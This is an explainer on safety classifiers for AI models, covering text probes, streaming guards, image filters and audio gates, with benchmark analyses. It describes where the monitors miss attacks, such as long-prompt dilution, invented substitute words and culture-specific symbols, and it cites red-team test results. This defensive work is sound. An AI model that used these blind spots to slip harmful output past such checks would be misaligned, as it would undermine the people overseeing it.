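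In a harmless exchange, the same weights have the opposite effect. If the score jumps to +4 at any point, nearly all the weight goes to that mistake, and the loss is about 4. This suits a gate that runs during the response, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a legitimate answer. In the researchers' tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most.

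### The final system

In the final system the probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage is a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but its score doesn't replace the probe's. The system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −5, the result is about zero, so a strongly negative classifier score can cancel out the probe's alarm. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

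The cascade's compute formula also applies when the first stage is a probe. c₁ is then practically zero, so the average compute is 0.055 × c₂. The earlier cascade used 0.433 × c₂, or 7.9 times as much, which matches the reduction of roughly 8 times that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Their comparison of all four systems sets the cost of the old design at 100:

| System | Relative compute cost | Refusal rate in production |
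|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refuses 50 requests in 100,000, compared with 36 for the cascade without a probe. The probe may be partly responsible, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The traffic may also have differed, because the rates were measured in different periods. All four rates are shares of total traffic and include correct refusals.

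Anthropic's announcement describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the first version in 2025. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own implementation of the old design. The large improvement is in cost, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The final system also did best against the paid testers, who found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, again too few for a precise rate.

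The 0.05% rate comes from what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They don't define the term, but in software engineering it usually means running a new system on live traffic and recording its decisions while the existing system still determines what users get. If they mean the same thing, the rate is the share of requests that the new gate would have refused.

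A shadow deployment tests a gate on real requests without the risk of annoying users. It can also compare the old and new gates on identical traffic. But it can't measure how users would react to refusals, because they never receive them. A blocked user might rephrase the question several times, which would add flags, or give up, which would remove later messages from the count. Reviewers still have to check which flags were correct and what the gate missed.

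### Very long prompts

Averaging over a short window works well because a short malicious request has a negligible effect on an average over a very long prompt. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code repositories. If someone puts a 100-token malicious request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request makes up about 0.01% of the text.

Kramár and colleagues tested several probes on prompts close to this maximum length. None of the probes in the table were trained on long prompts.

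| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest single-token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% |

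An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its average still missed suspicious passages in long prompts. Using the highest single scores caused false alarms, because at least one token in a million nearly always looks suspicious. Taking the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens avoided both problems. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better overall, but its training cost 22 times as much.

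Kramár and colleagues conclude that their best probes perform about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The performance comparison depends on their overall measure, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but the gap is larger on attacks alone. The 10-token probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21%.

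They also tried a cascade with a different rule from Anthropic's. The probe accepts prompts with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and only the uncertain cases in between go to Flash. A harmless prompt with a very high probe score is therefore rejected without a second check, whereas Anthropic's system would check it again. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

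### PGuard: activations of models that handle pictures

A multimodal model processes a picture's tokens in the same sequence as the text, so its activations combine the two and a probe doesn't need a separate component for images. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this in *PGuard* to build a gate for several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Without changing the Qwen model, PGuard reads the activations from three layers, weights the layers differently at each token, and estimates the probability of 29 kinds of risk.

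The researchers compared three ways of handling the order of the tokens:

- The stateless variant classifies each token from its own activations and stores nothing between tokens.
- The recurrent variant keeps a running summary. It starts with a summary of the prompt and updates it after each token of the response, using learned weights that set how much of the old summary to keep.
- The averaging variant keeps several running averages of the activations, some short and some long, and combines them with the activations of the current token.

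Each of these running averages follows the rule

m_t = α × h_t + (1 − α) × m_{t−1}

where h_t is the newest set of activations and m_{t−1} the previous average. A large α makes the average follow the last few tokens closely, while a small one preserves traces of much earlier text. Anthropic's probe averages its scores, whereas this variant averages the activations before it computes a score.

The table gives average F1 scores with Qwen3.5-9B as the protected model. The last column has the best result from a separate guard model in the same tests.

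| Material | Stateless | Recurrent | Averaging | Best separate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.834 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Text responses | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.881 (YuFeng-XGuard) |
| Prompts with images | 0.635 | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.474 (Llama Guard 4) |
| Responses to images | 0.644 | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.505 (Llama Guard 4) |

Keeping some record of earlier tokens helps most with responses and with images. On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, however, the stateless variant, which keeps no such record, scored higher (0.833) than the recurrent (0.789) and averaging (0.773) variants.

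On text, PGuard roughly matches the separate guard models. Its lead is much larger on images, but Lin and colleagues compared it with only two separate guards there. PGuard was also trained on the training portion of SPA-VL, one of the two datasets used for the image response scores. This probably isn't the main reason for the lead, because PGuard's recurrent variant scored 0.796 on the other dataset, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.515.

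With Qwen3.5-9B, the three variants wrongly flagged 14% to 16% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, while the separate text guards flagged 4% to 10%. F1 does not show this weakness.

PGuard's main advantage is its low overhead. On a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, the stateless and averaging variants reduced the number of tokens the system could produce per second by between 0.8% and 2.3%. Running a separate large guard model raised the total cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times that of the bare model. However, an operator has to choose the layers and retrain PGuard for every new model, even one from the same family.

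Lin and colleagues also used PGuard as the first stage of a cascade, with YuFeng-XGuard, which writes out its reasoning, as the second. On a test of jailbreaks, adding the second stage raised precision from 95.2% to 98.3%. Recall stayed at 95.2%, and could not have risen, because the second stage never receives the violations that the first one misses. The published percentages fit a test with as few as 62 violations, in which the second stage removed two of three false alarms. If the test was that small, the gain in precision rests on two cases and is weak evidence for the cascade. A larger test on ordinary instructions provides better evidence, since the share of responses blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%.

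### Stopping a response partway

A streaming gate checks a response as the model writes it, so it has to decide before the response is complete. *FreoStream* (2026), for example, labels each new token safe or unsafe and ends the response at the first unsafe label.

One flag is enough to end the response because the operator can't take back text that the user has read. If the gate waited for more evidence, the user could read the rest of a harmful answer. A gate that misses a harmful sentence may still catch the next one, but wrongly flagging a harmless sentence ends the response before the gate reaches text that might have cleared it. For example, an answer that begins by describing a common fraud may go on to explain how to avoid it.

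False alarms also add up over a long response. If a gate checks a harmless response n times and has a probability q of a false alarm each time, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 20 checks and a 0.5% chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent. Successive checks read much of the same text, so the real figure would usually be lower, but it can still be far higher than the error rate of a single check.

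*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on its own benchmark, where models write out their reasoning before they answer. It counted a false alarm if a guard flagged a safe response at any point. WildGuard, a guard model designed for finished responses, had an F1 of 95% when it read each response once, at the end. When it checked every partial response, it flagged 45% of the safe responses. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92% on finished responses and flagged 59% of the safe responses when it checked every partial one. A good score on complete responses is therefore poor evidence that a guard will work during streaming.

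SentGuard, the gate that Yu and colleagues developed, checks the model's response one sentence at a time. Single tokens often carry too little meaning to judge, and waiting for the whole response would either delay the answer or expose the user to all of it before the check. Each sentence stays in a hidden buffer until it passes. The guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so checking should add no noticeable delay after the first sentence, as long as the guard keeps up with the model.

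Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. The false alarm rate reached 15% on one benchmark. These benchmarks contain many sensitive subjects, so the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary traffic.

Lin and colleagues report that of the unsafe responses PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the responses it missed and doesn't show whether the text was already harmful when PGuard flagged it. The activations also carry information about the prompt, so PGuard may sometimes be reacting to a dangerous request before the model has written anything dangerous.

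In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, then compared it with the point at which two other streaming guards, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, intervened. Both guards tended to intervene too early, which the researchers attribute to keywords triggering them. An early flag counts as a quick success in a benchmark of unsafe responses, but in live use the same sensitivity to keywords would cut off harmless answers that contain them.

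If the service doesn't buffer its output, the user has already received everything generated before the flag. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for streaming with Claude 4 models, the text breaks off after one word, with no refusal message. The developer has to supply one, and must remove or rewrite the refused turn before the conversation can continue.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the response at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this method may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

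## Gates for images going in and coming out

A gate for images usually has to evaluate the whole image at once, whereas a streaming gate for text can cut off an answer after one bad sentence. Image gates check images that users supply, usually with text, for the model to describe or edit. They also check images the model has made to determine whether the user sees them.

When a user supplies an image, the accompanying text can change whether a gate should allow it. A portrait of a neighbor and the instruction "show this person in handcuffs outside a police station" are each harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for a fake photograph of an arrest. A gate that scored them separately could easily pass both. The problem grew when chatbots began to edit pictures. OpenAI (2025) listed image-to-image generation first among the new capabilities that bring new risks in its card for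 GPT-4o's image generator.

Some uploaded images are copies of pictures that investigators have already identified as illegal. Software can reduce each upload to a short code, called a hash, and compare it with a list of hashes of those pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists hash-matching services for known child sexual abuse material and separate classifiers for new material. A newly generated picture will rarely match anything on a list, so a gate on generated images needs a classifier.

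### Kinds of image filter

The simplest gate for an image generator is a keyword filter, which blocks a request if any word in the prompt is on a list. It takes almost no compute, and an operator can see why it blocked a request. But if "blood" is on the list, the filter can block a request for a blood orange, and it can miss a violent scene described in words that aren't listed.

A text-embedding classifier, such as LionGuard 2, scores the prompt's embedding, so it can catch wording that no blocklist contains. An image-embedding classifier scores the embedding of the finished image.

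Q16, which Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting published in 2022, also uses image embeddings, but it compares each picture with two learned directions, one safe and one unsafe. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space. In principle, a developer could compare a picture with the embeddings of two hand-picked words, such as "appropriate" and "inappropriate". Q16's developers instead adjusted the two reference embeddings, using pictures that people had rated, until they separated acceptable pictures from the rest. If v is the embedding of a new picture, u the unsafe direction and s the safe one, the score is

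P(unsafe) = exp(k cos(v, u)) / (exp(k cos(v, u)) + exp(k cos(v, s)))

The constant k controls how strongly the score reacts to small differences. Suppose k is 100 and the picture has a cosine of 0.23 with the unsafe direction and 0.20 with the safe one. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 by k gives 3, which produces a score of about 95%. The score depends only on this difference, so a picture that resembles neither direction still gets one. The score also doesn't identify which rule the picture broke.

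Llama Guard 4 processes text and images in one sequence, so it can judge a photograph together with the question about it. Meta made this 12-billion-parameter model by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model, and then trained it on about three text examples for every example with images. Its policy is a fixed list of 14 categories. The category for misuse of code-running tools applies only to text.

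Meta's own results for images are modest. According to the model page hosted by NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of violations in tests with a single image and 61% in tests with several, and it wrongly flagged 9% of allowed items in both. On English text it caught 69%. Its predecessor caught 10 percentage points fewer violations with one image and 20 fewer with several, although it could read only the last image in a set. All these figures come from classifying a model's outputs in conversations that may include pictures, so they don't show how well Llama Guard 4 would classify pictures made by an image generator.

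The most flexible option is a reasoning model that receives the written policy along with the item. OpenAI uses one internally, called Safety Reasoner, and developed gpt-oss-safeguard from it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding consistent labels under a policy, and it often launches new models with a stricter policy and more computing power for applying it.

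### How the older filters scored

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested keyword and embedding filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. Its benchmark has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, ranging from pornography to company logos. The generator made two pictures for each prompt, and the prompt counted as risky if either picture showed the intended violation. A model that reads both text and images judged the pictures using a description of what to look for in each case. It was 91.8% accurate.

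The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a risky picture with each filter in place.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Political figures | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Keyword list | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Text-embedding classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Image-embedding classifier | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
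| Q16 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

(The published average for the text-embedding classifier is 17.0%, but the 14 published figures average 24.7%. The 17.0% repeats the figure for the last category and is probably a slip.)

The image-embedding classifier detected most of the pornography and almost nothing else. Q16 detected most of the bloody pictures but little of the pornography. Neither recognized logos, a task they were not designed for.

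The keyword list has the best average of any single filter, but Zhang and colleagues wrote it for this dataset because existing lists missed too many of its risks. They had also rewritten the prompts to make their meaning clear, which helps a filter that matches words. The keyword list did badly against attacks that replaced the listed words with invented ones, while the text-embedding classifier did much better. The benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored zero, the best possible result.

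Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in pictures. This is probably true of these filters, but the counting method exaggerates the difference. A prompt filter prevents both pictures by blocking one request, whereas an image filter has to catch each picture separately. If both pictures are violations and the filter has an independent 60% chance of catching each one, it catches both only 36% of the time. Q16 reduced the share of risky prompts by about 35%, from 79% to 51%, so it may have caught considerably more than 35% of the risky pictures.

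### OpenAI's image stack

OpenAI's image stack has an upstream refusal stage and a reasoning monitor that checks the generator's inputs and then the finished picture. Safety classifiers make the upstream decision in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), but checks based on a language model make it in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September).

The input the monitor reads can differ from what the user typed. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, for example, the system can search the web and plan the picture before making it. The 2.5 card adds a check that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. This check is the most likely to catch the fake photograph of the neighbor's arrest, since neither the portrait nor the instruction is suspicious on its own.

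The monitor also applies a separate policy on biological risks. A picture can carry instructions as text or diagrams, which a filter trained to recognize blood or nudity would not flag. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert judged that a few of its pictures were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological policy for images and tested the monitor on 772 pictures in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text system, but gives neither figure. Reasoning models and human reviewers also look for misuse after users have received their pictures, and OpenAI can suspend accounts.

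Both cards describe a change in what OpenAI's evaluations count as a violation. The company used to match images against a taxonomy of banned content and now gives more weight to whether an output would cause real harm. An image that matched a banned category but was unlikely to hurt anyone could have counted as a violation under the old method but not under the new one, so comparing violation rates from before and after the change is risky.

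Images 2.6, released on November 4, 2026, can also make animated GIFs. It draws a sheet of sequential frames and plays them in a loop, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). This creates a new problem for the output check because the movement itself may be the violation. For example, a loop of a hand drawn across a throat is a threat, even though a single frame of the hand near the throat means little.

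OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its card for the release, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). The company added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but says violations involving motion remain hard to detect. In a test with 3,077 adversarial prompts, violations that the safeguards failed to block made up 1.72% of outputs from one version of the model and 2.14% from the other. The overall differences from Images 2.5 were not statistically significant.

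### What a check of the finished picture adds

A prompt check has to predict what the generator will draw. A request for a crowded political rally may produce an ordinary crowd, or one where somebody carries a flag with a banned symbol the user never mentioned. Only a check of the finished picture can tell these apart. It can also catch a violation that the prompt described indirectly.

The Images 2.0 card has useful data on this. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations, and a grader model judged each picture ten times, with the consensus deciding the label. OpenAI then measured whether the prompt check and the picture check would each have caught the violations. It repeated the test in thinking mode, running the prompts several times because that mode produced few violations. The published totals are enough to work out how much the two checks overlap:

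| Violating pictures caught by | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Picture check only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt check only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither check | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

In standard mode, the picture check caught 87.3% of the violations and the prompt check caught 77.2%. In thinking mode, they caught 76.9% and 47.8%. Thinking mode tends to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture, so the remaining violations may come from less obvious prompts. That would explain why the prompt check did so much worse.

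The two checks also tend to miss different pictures. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 violations in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode would have escaped both, compared with the 27 and 58 that actually did. An operator that already has a good prompt check can therefore gain a lot by adding a picture check. Adding a prompt check to a good picture check also helps, but less.

Checking the output also allows some requests that a prompt check would refuse unnecessarily. Although OpenAI wrote all 3,112 prompts to elicit violations, 78% of the pictures in standard mode were acceptable. According to the Llama Guard 4 page, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs did in some of Meta's internal tests, but it also caused more refusals.

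An output check can run only after the system has made the picture, so a user whose picture fails waits for the whole process and gets no image. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, a picture check working alone would have discarded 598 finished pictures. Running the prompt check first would have prevented 469 of those from being made, leaving 129 to discard. Images 2.6 needs as little as six seconds per picture at its fastest setting, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), and OpenAI charges developers $30 per million tokens of image output.

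Blocks at this stage can also be hard to count. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, includes the error message from a request for six pictures that returned none. The message lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer adds that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without an error. A tester who counted requests would therefore get a different block rate from one who counted pictures.

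### Pictures that offend only in some places

Checking both the prompt and the picture helps only if at least one filter can recognize the violation. In parts of East Asia, writing a person's name in a certain color of ink marks the person as dead, so a picture of a classmate's name in that color can be a cruel joke there but harmless elsewhere. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of cases like this, where the harm depends on culture.

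It has 10,709 culture-specific prompts for six regions, covering ten types of harm such as hate, mockery and religious offense. The researchers first collected symbols, gestures and practices with a documented harmful meaning in one region, each with at least two independent sources. Two student researchers, at least one a native speaker, had to accept each item. A language model then rewrote ordinary harmful prompts into everyday scenes containing one of these elements, without explaining its meaning. A model in a second role checked that the scene was faithful to the source and looked harmless to outsiders. A native speaker then confirmed that each final prompt was harmful in its region. The 2,648 controls are harmful prompts that need no local knowledge to understand.

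Jang and colleagues ran a subset of the prompts through five image generators, each with a prompt filter and a built-in image filter. The table shows the percentage that passed both.

| Generator | Culture-specific prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| SDXL 0.9 | 96.7 | 90.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 96.7 | 87.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 94.4 | 83.6 |
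| FLUX.1-dev | 96.1 | 89.3 |

The culture-specific prompts passed more often than the openly harmful controls on every generator, as one would expect if the filters respond to surface cues such as explicit words or nudity. But the filters also let through more than four-fifths of the controls, so a lack of cultural knowledge can't explain most of their misses.

The test was also small. The published percentages fit 180 culture-specific prompts and 140 controls. If so, the widest gap, 94.4% against 83.6%, comes from 10 blocked culture-specific prompts and 23 blocked controls. That gap is probably more than chance, but part of it may come from the mix of topics. In the full benchmark, the controls include no political or religious harm, and a much larger share of them cover self-harm and fraud. Passing both filters also doesn't prove that the generator drew the offensive detail correctly.

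A larger test supports the explanation based on surface cues. Jang and colleagues generated an image for every prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran its standard safety checker on the results. The checker passed 99.2% of the culture-specific images and 96.9% of the controls. It also passed 93.3% of images made from an older set of harmful prompts, but only 35.8% of those in the sexual category, so in practice it is a filter for sexual content.

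Llama Guard 4 fits the pattern less neatly. Given only the prompts, it blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific ones and 50.5% of the controls, so it did slightly better on the prompts that were supposed to be harder. Jang and colleagues point to the differences between types of harm. The model blocked 78% of the culture-specific prompts about privacy, which often contain a telling word, but only 37% of those about religion, where the offense usually lies in a symbol. This suggests that the model has trouble with symbols, but without religious controls it is hard to know how much of the low figure comes from them and how much from its general weakness on religious offense. Meta also designed the model for conversations, not for requests to image generators.

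Giving the judge local knowledge might help. A language model rated the harm in each prompt from 0 to 10, once with no cultural instructions and once in the role of an expert on the region, with a paragraph of background. The expert role raised the average rating for culture-specific prompts from 6.92 to 7.74 and barely changed the ratings for control prompts.

They then varied only the background paragraph for the East Asian expert. The average was 7.67 with the right paragraph, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with the one for Europe. The right paragraph added 0.22 points, so much of the improvement may come from telling the model to act as an expert. The wrong paragraph lowered the average by 0.29, which is a problem for an operator who wants to use one policy worldwide.

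## Gates for speech and other sound

The simplest gate for speech transcribes the recording and runs a text gate on the transcript. An operator can reuse a guard model and a policy written for text, but the verdict then depends only on the words. "I'll see you after school" may be an arrangement between friends or a threat, depending on the tone. A sexual remark is a much more serious violation in a child's voice than in an adult's, though the transcripts are identical. A false claim about an election does more damage in the voice of a well-known politician. A recording of gunfire or screams may produce an empty transcript.

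Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) say in *Protect* that transcription discards things such as tone, emotion and background sounds. Their guard model, which also takes text and images, processes the sound directly. They found few public recordings with safety labels to train it on, so they had text-to-speech software read their text examples aloud and gave each recording the label of its text. They varied the accent, speed and emotion, and added noise such as traffic and café chatter to some recordings.

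This method can't teach a model that tone changes meaning, because a harmless sentence is still labeled "passed" when the software reads it in an angry voice. Avinash and colleagues want the variety to make the model rely on the words, which should help it treat different accents equally. But a guard model trained this way is unlikely to learn to recognize a threat that depends on tone, even though it has access to the sound. To train it to do that, someone would have to label recordings by how they sound.

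### What transcription errors do

Speech recognition makes mistakes, and a text classifier can't check the transcript against the recording. If a speaker says "I'll shoot him" and the software writes "I'll suit him", the word that marks the threat is gone. A potter's "kiln" transcribed as "kill" could instead cause a false rejection. Punctuation is also unreliable, so if a teacher reads an abusive message aloud to report it, the transcript may not show where the quotation begins and ends.

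To reduce the effect of speech-recognition errors, Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, converted training text to speech and back to text so that their classifier learned from examples with realistic errors. Its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on transcripts of spoken test clips, and from 93.2% to 95.9% on clips made to test the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs. This means it made 35% to 40% fewer mistakes. Much of the speech in these tests is synthetic and clear, so recognition errors are presumably more common on a bad phone line.

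### AudioGuard

Kang and colleagues' gate, AudioGuard, runs two classifiers in parallel. One, SoundGuard, analyzes the raw audio waveform. It adds a small new classifier to a network that other researchers had trained to tell speakers apart. Its labels cover the voices of children and of more than 6,000 public figures, as well as sounds such as gunfire, distress, forced entry and crashes.

The other, ContentGuard, transcribes the recording with the speech recognition model Whisper and scores the transcript with a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3. It can label the text safe or assign it to one of 15 categories, including fraud, harassment and misinformation.

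Rules then join the two sets of scores. Rule r applies when

φ_r(s, c) = (s_k ≥ τ_k for every k in S_r) ∧ (c_l ≥ τ_l for every l in C_r)

is true. Here s_k is the waveform classifier's score for label k, and c_l is the transcript classifier's score for category l. S_r and C_r are the labels and categories that the rule uses, each τ is a threshold, and ∧ means "and".

Suppose an operator wants to block misinformation in a public figure's voice, and sets a rule that blocks any clip whose voice score and misinformation score are both above 0.5. A clip that sounds like a head of government falsely announces that polling stations have closed early. It scores 0.91 for voice and 0.74 for misinformation, so the gate blocks it. If an unknown speaker said the same words, the voice score might be 0.08 and the rule wouldn't apply. The rule also wouldn't apply to a recipe read in the head of government's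 voice, because the misinformation score would be close to zero.

A rule can also use only one of the classifiers. For example, an operator could send any clip with gunfire to a human reviewer, whatever the transcript contains. When several rules apply, a priority order determines whether the gate allows, blocks or holds the clip. The operator can change the rules and thresholds without retraining anything, but can only combine labels that the classifiers already have.

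If a rule blocks a clip only when both classifiers give it a high score, a violation gets through when either one misses it, as in a cascade, but a harmless clip is blocked only if both score it high. By contrast, either the prompt check or the picture check in OpenAI's image generator can block a request.

The waveform classifier also has gaps. Its labels identify whose voice a clip resembles, not whether the voice is artificial, so a news podcast that plays a genuine recording of a politician making a false claim could trigger the same rule as an imitation. The labels cover only the people on a list, which doesn't include someone's daughter whose voice a scammer has cloned. The classifier also has no label for an ordinary speaker's tone, so a threat that depends on tone could get past both classifiers.

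Watermarks can help show whether a voice is artificial. Since July 31, 2026, supported audio from OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models has carried a hidden signal that the company's verification tool can detect, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A recording without the signal isn't necessarily genuine, since another company's generator may have produced it.

### AudioSafetyBench

Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench to test AudioGuard. They collected the published rules of more than 20 platforms for podcasts, calls, messages and live streams, and combined them into one list of audio risks. Language models wrote realistic lines for each risk, and speech software read them aloud, sometimes in a child's voice or the cloned voice of a celebrity. The non-speech clips came from public recordings and sound-effect libraries.

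The benchmark has 13,535 clips in English, and translations extend its spoken part to 17 languages. The English test set for spoken content has 4,275 violations and the same number of difficult allowed cases, such as news reports, history lessons and safety training that contain alarming words. Other allowed clips contain alarming sounds, such as a siren in a film.

The researchers kept a violation only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag it. This makes the test hard, and it means the results don't measure how well a transcript check works on everyday speech. The researchers also kept only clips on which three human reviewers agreed, which removes many borderline cases.

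For the main comparison, the researchers asked five general audio models to act as judges. An answer was correct only if it got both the voice and the content right. These are the results for the speech part, together with the average time per clip:

| System | Content correct | Voice and content correct | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.936 | 0.832 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.934 | 0.357 | 3.2 |
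| GPT-Audio | 0.846 | 0.289 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.824 | 0.245 | 1.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.523 | 0.235 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.801 | 0.194 | 0.8 |

Gemini 3 judged the content about as well as AudioGuard did, so nearly all of AudioGuard's lead over it comes from recognizing the voice. The researchers asked each general model to answer with the celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and software compared the answer with the correct one letter by letter. A model that recognized a famous politician but gave the wrong name would get no credit, although the rule about misinformation only requires knowing that the speaker is a public figure.

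Some developers also train their models not to identify people by voice. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT‑4o was trained to refuse such requests and did so 98% of the time when it should have. If GPT-Audio has similar training, its score of 0.289 partly reflects a privacy safeguard. The comparison is good evidence that an operator who needs to recognize voices should use a classifier built for the purpose, but weak evidence that general models are bad at judging what people say.

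The times are not directly comparable either. AudioGuard ran on the researchers' own graphics processor, while Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio ran on their vendors' computers, so their times include sending the recording over the internet and waiting for a reply. A customer would experience both delays, but the times don't show which system needs less computation.

Background noise lowered AudioGuard's joint accuracy on the speech part from 0.832 to 0.793. The scores of GPT-Audio (0.289 to 0.274) and Gemini 3 (0.357 to 0.355) fell less, but they started much lower, and AudioGuard was still far more accurate with noise.

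Language made a bigger difference. The transcript classifier, trained only on English, had an F1 of 0.86 in English but between 0.56 and 0.69 in the other 16 languages. It outperformed the untrained base model in every language, and Kang and colleagues conclude that English training transfers well. That conclusion needs some caution, because flagging every clip would score 0.67 if half the clips are violations, and the classifier scored below that in 13 of the 17 languages.

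The comparison assumes that the F1 score is for classifying clips as safe or unsafe, and that the translated clips have the same ratio of safe to unsafe as the English ones. If the score is instead an average over the 15 categories, 0.67 is the wrong number to compare it with.

The published results also leave out the false rejection rate. Half of the English content set consists of difficult allowed cases, but the paper combines them with the violations in a single accuracy figure, so an operator can't tell how often AudioGuard would block allowed content such as a history lesson.

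### Figures that don't fit together

Several of the paper's figures contradict each other. A joint answer is correct only if both parts are correct, so on the same clips

P(sound) + P(content) − 1 ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of P(sound) and P(content)

where each P is the share of correct answers. For clips without speech, only the sound counts, so the joint accuracy and the sound-only accuracy should be equal. The published figures break these limits in several places:

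| Clips | System | Sound only | Content only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech | AudioGuard | 0.815 in the text, 0.875 in the appendix | – | 0.876 |
| Non-speech | Gemini 3 | 0.573 | – | 0.749 |
| ElevenLabs | AudioGuard | 0.790 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| Nemotron-Audio | AudioGuard | – | 0.862 | 0.913 |
| Nemotron-Audio | GPT-Audio | – | 0.605 | 0.894 |

The 0.815 is probably a typo, since the appendix gives 0.875, which matches the joint figure apart from rounding. The appendix repeats the 0.790 for the ElevenLabs clips, so it doesn't resolve that contradiction. The joint figure of 0.890 appears in two more of the appendix's tables, and the averages there depend on it, so 0.790 is more likely to be the mistake. If 0.790 is right, the true joint accuracy is between 0.749 and 0.790, which is still above Gemini 3's 0.732.

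The difference between Gemini 3's two non-speech figures matters more, because it changes the size of AudioGuard's lead. AudioGuard leads by about 13 percentage points in the joint table and 30 in the sound-only table, though both should be reporting the same measure.

In the speech results, each of the six systems has a joint accuracy exactly equal to its sound-only accuracy. That would require every system to get the content right on every clip where it got the sound right, including Audio Flamingo 3, which was wrong about the content almost half the time. The "joint" column may contain sound-only scores. If so, AudioGuard's true joint accuracy could be as low as 0.768, but Gemini 3's can't be higher than 0.357.

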